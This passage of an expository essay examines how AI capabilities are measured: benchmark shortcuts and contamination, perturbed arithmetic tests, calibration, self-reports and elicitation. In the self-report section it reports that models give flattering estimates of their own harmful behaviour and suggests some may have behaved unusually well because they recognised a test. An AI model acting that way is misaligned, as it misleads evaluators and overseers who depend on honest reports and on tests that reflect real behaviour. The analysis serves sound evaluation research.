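The new pairs were also harder for people. Volunteers recruited online averaged 76% on them, compared with 92% for similar volunteers on the public test, so a 16-point drop in a model's score would not have shown that it was using a shortcut. But the volunteers did about equally well where the rule worked (75%) and where it failed (77%), which suggests they were not relying on it. Three linguists averaged 97%, so the questions had answers that a careful reader could find.

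McCoy and colleagues then retrained the models with 30,000 similar examples added, equal to about 8% of the original training set. Most of the models did very well on the new test. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled a few of those types correctly but failed completely on others. It had learned something more general than the added examples, but not the whole rule of inference. The original failure showed what the models had learned from their data, not the limit of what such models could learn.

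### Memorised questions

Developers train today's language models on a large part of the public internet, where many benchmarks are also published. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It gives the model a way to succeed that does not depend on how the questions are worded, so rebalancing them does not help, and the examiner has to write new ones.

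In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The writers worked without help from a language model, and the new set was called GSM1k. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price he must sell at to make $24.

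A lower score on GSM1k could just mean that the new problems were harder, so the researchers matched the old and new problems on the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In a 15-minute test of how many problems people could solve, they averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

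Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models showed a drop, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or none. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions also tended to drop more (r² = 0.36), as expected if they had partly memorised the questions. The relationship is moderate, so memorisation is probably not the whole explanation.

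Even the models whose scores dropped had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its capability, since it scored 6 points lower on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama model more than 25 times its size.

The size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model has memorised. Suppose that a model can solve a share *c* of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the ones it can't solve. Then:

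Score on the old test = c + (1 − c) × m

Score on the new test = c

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised 15% of the rest will score 66% on the old test and 60% on the new one, a drop of 6 points. A model that can solve 95% and has memorised the entire test will drop only 5 points, from 100% to 95%. Memorising an easy test adds little to a strong model's score, so a small drop does not show that the model's training data was clean.

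Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for why the leading models did well on the new problems. Their developers may have removed GSM8K from the training data, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for that model alone. This seems right. Someone who only wants to know whether a model can do school arithmetic can use the new score and ignore contamination. Memorisation could raise a model's score much more on harder tests, because they contain more problems that the model cannot otherwise solve.

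### Names, numbers and irrelevant details

An examiner can alter old problems instead of writing new ones. A model that has learned how to solve a problem about a shopper buying apples should still solve it when the shopper's name and the number of apples change, but a model that has memorised the original answer will get it wrong.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a further test, the paper added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The problem asks how many kiwis he has, and the answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and a small Llama model both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

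The researchers tested 25 models. These are the percentages that five of them got right:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. Their results for new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and the Llama model's rose slightly. By the researchers' count, 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical new version, but all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers than the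 new versions, nearly every model would have dropped without having memorised anything. The new versions did have more three-digit answers than GSM8K, although Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that modern models can easily handle numbers of that size.

The original scores are also imprecise, because each comes from only 100 problems. If Phi-3-mini's true success rate were 85%, its score would typically vary by about 3.6 points through chance alone, so a drop of 4.3 points would be unremarkable. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argued that the study should have allowed for chance in both sets of scores instead of treating the original scores as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that on these assumptions the drops would not be statistically significant, but think that significance tests add little to their main argument.

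Treating the two sets of problems as unrelated may be too cautious, since each new problem is a version of an old one. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 models with publicly available weights, using a statistical model that allows for differences between individual questions. It finds that the drops in performance are often statistically weak and partly due to biases in the dataset. It does identify some specific ways in which models fail on the altered problems, but those problems are poor evidence that models in general cannot reason.

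Chance cannot explain the results for the irrelevant clause, where GPT-4o lost about 32 points. The dispute here is whether the clause was really irrelevant. People who mention that five kiwis are small usually have a reason, and a model might sensibly infer that the small ones don't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones. On these, the drop in scores was almost the same as in the original study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then removed every problem in which a reasonable person might think the added clause affected the answer. For example, it removed one that gave last month's price as well as today's, but kept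 one that offered a discount on orders larger than the customer's. On the 117 remaining problems, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

The post presents this as evidence that the original findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o was in the original study, and it also did well on the filtered problems. The choice of problems therefore seems to explain more of the difference than progress since 2024 does.

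The filter may have made the test too easy, however. GPT-5.5 kept only 12% of the problems, and it may consider a clause ambiguous for the same reasons that the clause misleads other language models. If so, it would have removed the problems that reveal the weakness. When Claude Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% and often disagreed with GPT-5.5 about individual problems, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Giving the problems to people would be a better check. The models' answer of 185 to the kiwi problem is probably a mistake, because the small kiwis still count towards the total. If most people answered 190, that would show that 185 is a mistake and not a reasonable reading.

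Ambiguity also doesn't explain one of the original experiments well. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems before each question, each with an irrelevant clause that the solution ignored. These examples should have made it clear that such clauses should be ignored, but the small Llama model did no better than before and a Phi-3 model did slightly worse. These small models, at least, seem to have had trouble ignoring irrelevant details. The evidence suggests that the newer models can ignore a clearly irrelevant detail, but it doesn't show how often they misjudge one that most people would ignore.

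### Why a lower score may not mean a missing capability

A change that blocks a shortcut can easily make the problem harder too. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested problems with one or two extra clauses that affected the answer. One of their original problems is to find the cost of a 60-minute call when the price per minute drops after 10 minutes. The longest version adds a second price drop after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. Gemma2-9b-it got 79% of the ordinary versions right but 42% of those with two extra clauses. GPT-4o fell from 95% to 88%, and o1-preview stayed at about 94%.

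Mirzadeh and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses, and consider this consistent with pattern-matching. But the discount clause alone requires the solver to work out the total, compare it with $10 and take off a quarter. A schoolchild who understands each of these steps may still forget one, and we wouldn't conclude that she can't do arithmetic. The longer problems show how far a model's skill extends, but not whether its success on the shorter ones was genuine.

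An examiner can check whether the new version of a test is simply harder by giving both versions to people who have the capability. If they find the new version equally easy, as they did with GSM1k, greater difficulty is a poor explanation for a model's lower score. If they find it harder, the examiner has to look at which questions the model gets wrong. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models were using a shortcut that would make them fail on one half of the questions and succeed on the other, and this is what happened. Similarly, a model that mechanically uses every number in the kiwi problem will answer exactly 185, while wrong answers scattered between 150 and 250 would suggest poor arithmetic.

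How hard people find a problem is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine, since a task like long multiplication is slow for a person but trivial for a calculator. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested two older models, trained before GSM8K came out, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets of problems. This was a sensible check, but those models were so weak at arithmetic that their scores had little room to differ.

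Even a real drop in accuracy usually shows that a capability is narrower than it seemed rather than absent. GPT-4o still solved 63% of the problems that contained an irrelevant clause, which it could not have done without some ability to solve arithmetic problems. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A teacher who writes clear exercises could rely on it more safely than a shop answering customers' rambling emails. A capability can also have other gaps. For example, a model may explain a concept correctly and then misapply it.

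### A coding benchmark that erred in both directions

A wrong score can also come from the marking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers had widely used to compare how well models write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real fault that programmers reported and fixed in a public software project. The model is given the report and the faulty code, and has to repair the code. Automatic tests that the model does not see then check whether the repair works.

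OpenAI had built the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers remove problems that had unfair tests from an earlier version. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

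They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way and rejected others that worked just as well. One set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features not included in the description. For example, one description mentioned a single fault, but the tests covered two others as well. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

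The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model often failed, and bad tests are likely to be most common among those. It amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. If nobody could pass those 82 except by luck, a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time. Much of the models' apparent limit may therefore have been due to the benchmark.

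The same benchmark also gave models credit they had not earned. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth about 6 points on a test of this size. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that this setting had been added to the software around that version, so it had evidently learned about the real fix during training.

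To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official repair and tried to get the other model to reproduce it from memory. All three models reproduced details of some problems or their repairs. OpenAI's published examples vary in strength as evidence. GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software should not query its database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could guess most of the repair from that. Gemini received only the problem's identification number and reproduced the repair down to the line numbers, which it could hardly have guessed.

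OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so it is unclear how far contamination raised the scores. A model that remembered a four-line fix might also have been able to find it unaided. The 31 nearly impossible problems are better evidence that models relied on memory, because their descriptions did not contain enough information to pass the tests.

On these problems, the two errors together favour models that have seen the answers. A model that repairs the fault correctly but chooses its own name for a function fails, while one that remembers the official name passes. A developer that carefully removed the problems from its training data would therefore look worse. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

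OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. But NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later audit by the company found defects in about 30% of the 731 public problems that were serious enough to misrepresent a model's performance, including tests that were again too strict. A model that fails such a problem may have repaired the software correctly, and the only way to find out is for someone who understands the code to read the repair.

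## Confidence, self-report and explanation as signs of knowledge

An engineer can check a model's repair by reading it, but most users can't check a model's answers that way. Someone who asks about a rash or a lease often has to judge the answer by how confident it sounds, how well it explains the subject, and how the model describes its own abilities. These signs are easy to collect, but a model can produce all of them without having the knowledge.

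### Calibration and its limits

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A user who believed the stated confidence would expect 20 mistakes but get 40.

A well-calibrated model's confidence can still be useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, such a model has a calibration error of zero but gives its right and wrong answers the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Conversely, a model that is right half the time, and states 99% for its right answers and 98% for its wrong ones, is badly calibrated but has an AUC of 1, so a user who noticed the pattern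 could pick out every mistake.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made in a task with images. The model gave its choices an average probability of 97%, but only 53% were right. A single adjustment to all the probabilities removed almost the whole gap. But the probabilities still gave the user little idea which placements to doubt, as the AUC was 0.64 before the adjustment and 0.62 after.

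Early results on language models were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave to the options matched how often those options were correct. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, so the good result depended partly on the format.

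Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUC of 0.86. When it was trained only on trivia, the AUC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for completing stories and 0.62 for school mathematics problems. The model had learned something general about its limits, but a user could not assume that this would apply to a new kind of task.

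Even an accurate prediction of success need not be a sign of knowledge. A model asked to name a composite number (one with factors other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random. It could correctly predict this success rate without knowing what a composite number is.

More recent studies usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number, since companies often do not reveal the underlying probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions and scored the replies with the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both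 scored 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is a weak conclusion when the two leading scores are equal to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.143 by always stating 82.7%. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some of this was probably easy, because a quarter of the questions concerned things that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The only human participant, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 despite being right only about 70% of the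 time.

The reliability of a stated 80% confidence also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence grew as a task became harder, so a user who has checked a model's confidence on easy questions doesn't know how reliable it is on hard ones. It also found that confidence matched accuracy more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

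Unsolved mathematical problems are an extreme case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its chance for each. They excluded 13, mostly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model's average stated chance on the other 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, checked all nine solutions, although some of the formal proofs assume geometric facts without proving them.

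The model's estimates still had an AUC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given a chance of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that a mathematician could use the estimates to choose which problems to try first, but should not take them literally. This advice is sensible, but it is based on only nine successes. The standard error of the AUC is roughly 0.1, and even that figure assumes the problems are independent, although five of the nine solutions came from two groups of closely linked problems.

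A model's confidence is informative when tests on questions of similar kind and difficulty have shown that it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The user can then adjust the stated confidence levels to match how often the model was right.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A user can also ask the same question several times. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers vary, and an answer that recurs often may be more likely to be right. If six of eight answers are 42, the agreement is 0.75. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence in three medium-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks. It also averaged the two. If the six answers of 42 had an average stated confidence of 0.9, the combined score would be (0.75 + 0.9) /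 2 = 0.825.

These are the average AUCs:

| Sign | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, two answers | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Both combined, two answers | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, eight answers | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, eight answers | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, eight answers | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

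Agreement between two answers is a crude sign of knowledge because the answers either match or differ, which leaves many ties. Combining agreement with stated confidence over two answers worked better than using either sign alone over eight, presumably because the two signs tend to fail on different questions. In law, stated confidence from one answer had an AUC of only 0.57, while agreement among eight answers reached 0.67.

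Comparing repeated answers is good at exposing careless slips, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. Suppose a model answers each question eight times, and all eight answers match on 90% of the questions it gets right. If its errors were all slips, and all eight answers matched on only 5% of the questions it gets wrong, unanimity would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Now suppose half of its errors come from false beliefs, which produce eight matching answers 80% of the time. All eight answers would then match on (0.5 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.425, or 42.5%, of the questions it gets wrong, and the likelihood ratio would drop to about 2.

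Eight answers from one model are thus more like Goldman's guru and his disciples than like eight independent experts. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) replaced the participants in psychology experiments with repeated samples from a single model, and found the samples far more alike than any human sample. The experiment concerned opinions and choices rather than factual errors, so it is only indirect evidence that models repeat their mistakes. Still, a user would learn more from agreement between models trained on different material, or between a model's answer and a calculation that doesn't rely on the same belief.

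### What models say about themselves

Asking a model whether it knows the answer is simpler still, but its reply may not match how it answers the question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite when asked which type of coal is brown and fibrous. When the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the question, the model said it did not know, rather like Radford's examinee. On another question, the same model said it did not know when asked the question directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew.

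Developers can't test a model in every situation it will meet, so they would like to rely on its descriptions of itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined whether such descriptions are really about the model that gives them. They studied nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, on nine evaluations. One evaluation measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each of a range of academic subjects. Each model predicted its own rate for each subject, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

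A model could do well here using only general information about how AI systems usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and compared the model's behaviour with other models' answers about themselves. They also used the other models' average measured behaviour as a baseline, which requires no input from the model.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
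|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.16 |
| The model's answers about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
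| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The figure for other models' answers is slightly inflated because averaging over several models removes noise. A fairer comparison is whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. The answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models, so they contained almost nothing specific to the model.

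The evaluation most relevant to an examiner measured each model's accuracy in different subjects. Models' self-descriptions in answer to the abstract question had a correlation of 0.06 with their accuracy, compared with 0.83 for other models' results. This comparison is weak evidence about whether models can know themselves, because they mostly find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. But someone who can't test a model in a subject should clearly look up how similar models scored instead of asking it.

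Models differed much more on two evaluations of whether they follow rules during longer tasks. Their predictions about themselves had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 with their behaviour, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for their predictions about AI agents in general. However, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so the higher correlations may not reflect self-knowledge.

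Models' answers were also more flattering when the question was about themselves. Given a description of the situation, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rates they estimated for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't.

The study leaves open the possibility that models have some self-knowledge. Predictions from the exact questions still had a small correlation of 0.12 with a model's own behaviour after the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour. The three most advanced models described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement. The researchers also ran these three only with little reasoning, and some may have recognised that they were being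 tested and behaved unusually well.

Other experiments have found some privileged self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text, and each predicted its own success slightly better than the other's. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal state and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At one strength of injection, Google's Gemma3-27B answered yes in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none without one. A yes was therefore excellent evidence of an injection, but a no was very weak evidence against one because the model missed most injections.

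Gemma's reports became informative through its later training. Before that training, it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. In the trained model, removing an internal direction linked to refusing requests raised the hit rate to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate to 7.3%, so the model could evidently detect more than it normally reported.

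These findings are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar, who suggest an explanation. An injected pattern is present in the same computation that produces the model's report, but no single computation contains a record of how often the model gives in to pressure across thousands of conversations. They also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviours, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their answers partly described their behaviour before training. A self-report about a general habit or ability deserves weight only if it predicts the model's results better than the same model's answers about AI systems in general do.

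### Explaining a concept and using it

A good explanation looks like better evidence than a claim to know, because a person usually needs to understand a concept in order to explain it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the inference may fail for a model even if it works for people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example valid or invalid, and call the correct one f*. Their argument is roughly this:

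1. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus in the same way.
2. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, a *keystone*, that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer entirely correctly. If a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone, then f = f*.
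3. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and still answer every keystone question correctly.
4. So passing the test shows understanding in a model only if its possible misunderstandings are like those of people.

They call this kind of failure *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages said to have been only façades. Their formal condition for the test to work on models is that the set of interpretations possible for models equals the set possible for people. That is sufficient, but stricter than necessary. The test would also work if models had only some of the human misunderstandings, or had others of their own that the keystone happened to detect. It fails only if a model can pass it while misunderstanding the concept.

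GPT-4o provided an example. It correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete a poem in that form, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme. To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they often failed to use the concept:

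| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | About 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which a particular player has a dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% |

The paper gives the classification figure as 55%. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 100% correspond to chance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, complains that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The complaint is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the paper had not doubled.

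The LessWrong post's better objection is that nobody gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would hardly make, but these don't show how often people would fail on the whole set. Some of the questions may also have had debatable answers. For example, the psychological bias questions relied on experts' labels for 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The post's guess that people would fail less often than the models did is likely right, but a human comparison like the one McCoy and colleagues made for their sentence pairs would have settled it.

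A further experiment avoided disputed labels by comparing each model's answers with each other. The researchers asked a model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time. Such a large difference suggests that this kind of incoherence is not inevitable in language models, although a consistent model can still be wrong. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

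The argument about definitions does not depend on the exact rates. A sign that appears 94% of the time can't separate candidates well unless nearly all of them have the knowledge. Suppose the model could not use the concept in half the cases. Even if it defined the concept correctly in every case where it could use it, it must also have done so in at least 88% of the cases where it could not. A correct definition would then have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.88, or about 1.1.

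An examiner can learn more by asking the model to apply the concept to new cases. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated this by requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition. They found that this only modestly improved how well a pass predicted success on ten further questions. If success meant getting all ten right, the standard was strict, because a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only about 35% of the time.

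Failing to apply a definition doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept, either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which had an essential part missing. In 78 cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted a faulty definition when reasoning at length, although at least one model without such reasoning rejected it. One faulty definition of standby redundancy, in which a spare component takes over when the main one fails, left out the condition about failure. GPT-5.2 supplied that condition in its written reasoning, then marked the definition as correct. It seems to have known the term but read the definition too generously. An examiner who looked only at its verdict would have concluded that it didn't know the term.

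## Experiments that change how the question is asked: failure despite the capability

A model can fail a question despite having the knowledge to answer it. It may read a definition too generously, as GPT-5.2 did, or it may fail because the wording is odd, the answer format is unfamiliar or the test software has deleted the model's notes. An examiner who asks only once can't distinguish these causes from missing knowledge, so she has to ask in other ways. Testers call this *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a capability the model already has.

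Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a model knows a fact, and that a model that knows it would still fail on 60% of wordings. If a model without the knowledge always fails, one failure lowers the probability that the model knows the fact to about 38%. Failing on five different wordings lowers it to about 7%, but only if the failures are independent. If all five wordings require an answer in a format the model can't produce, the last four failures add no evidence. The examiner therefore learns more from varying the questions widely than from asking many similar ones.

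### Thirty ways to ask a question

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried this on factual questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly. They combined 30 paraphrases of each question with three instructions to answer briefly and five settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, allowing up to 450 attempts per question. If any attempt gave the right answer, they counted the knowledge as *accessible*.

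By this standard, the models had access to the answer for 62% of the questions they had got wrong. On 36% they were wrong every time and never expressed doubt, and on the other 2% they were never right but expressed doubt at least once. Kim and colleagues then added an instruction telling the model it could say "I don't know". The share of accessible answers rose only slightly, to 64%, but the share of questions on which the models were always wrong and never expressed doubt fell from 36% to 4%. Evidently the models had sounded sure partly because the original prompt didn't invite them to say they didn't know. However, a single expression of doubt in hundreds of attempts was enough to keep a question out of the 4%, so that figure may make the models seem more likely to express doubt than they are.

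Kim and colleagues assembled their questions to include each kind of response, so the 62% does not estimate what share of a model's mistakes are recoverable in general. Their procedure is practical, though, because about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same classification as all 30.

However, counting any success seems too generous. Gemma answered the typical recovered question correctly on only about five of 30 variants (17%), and Llama on about four (13%), so someone who asked it once would usually get a wrong answer. One right answer in hundreds of attempts also falls well short of the reliability that Harding and Sharadin require.

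Some of the successes may also be lucky guesses. If a model can only narrow the answer to seven places and picks among them at random, it will be right about 14% of the time, which is close to the typical rate for recovered questions. In 30 independent attempts, it would almost certainly be right at least once. Even with 100 equally likely answers, the chance of at least one success would be 26%. The real chance is probably lower, because a model tends to repeat the same answer, so its attempts are not independent.

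The researchers did check whether their paraphrases hinted at the answer, and found that, on average, a paraphrase made the right answer no more probable than the original question did. This makes hints an unlikely explanation, but the model could still have guessed some answers correctly by luck. An examiner could measure the effect of luck by running the same procedure on questions whose answers the model can't know, like the one about the kiosk in Madrid. The share of those answers that the procedure "recovered" would be its false-alarm rate.

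Luck is unlikely to explain all the recoveries. When a question has hundreds of plausible answers, a model that is right four times in 30 must have some relevant information. Kim and colleagues also tested existing methods for correcting wrong answers, using only the original question. They applied these methods to errors that had been detected from the model's uncertainty. The methods corrected about 30% of the errors where a paraphrase had recovered the answer, but only 4% of those where the model had been wrong every time without expressing doubt. The classification therefore helps predict which errors can be corrected, although questions that are easy to guess may also be easy to correct by chance.

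Kim and colleagues point out that adding more variants can only move a question from inaccessible to accessible, so they treat the inaccessible share as an upper limit. But each extra attempt is another chance to answer correctly by luck, so the accessible share isn't a lower limit on what the model knows. Reporting how often the model answered each question correctly would be more informative, as would choosing the best wording on one set of questions and testing it on another.

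### The same fact in different formats

Paraphrases keep the task the same, but a model may fail when the task changes. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false questions. The true-or-false questions paired true statements with false ones, so a model that always answered yes would gain nothing.

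They wanted to know whether a model stores a fact once and consults the same store for every task. If it does, a model that can name Paris when asked an open question should also pick Paris from a list, provided it can handle multiple choice at all. This gives a prediction about training:

Step when the fact appears on the new task ≤ the later of (step when it first appears on any other task; step when the model becomes competent at the new task)

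Elhelo and colleagues tested the prediction on saved versions of two OLMo models, whose developers publish copies from many stages of training. The prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 combinations of fact and task for the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

A fact that appeared late still counted as a failure, so these figures do not mean that the finished models lacked half the facts in some format. A model also counted as competent at a task once it could reliably retrieve only a quarter of the facts, so it may still have handled the format itself poorly. When the researchers changed how probable the right answer had to be, the failure rate ranged from 33.5% to 50.9%. A separate analysis avoids the question of timing by using only the finished 7-billion-parameter model. The particular pairing of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in how probable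 the right answer was, beyond the effects of some facts being better known and some formats being harder.

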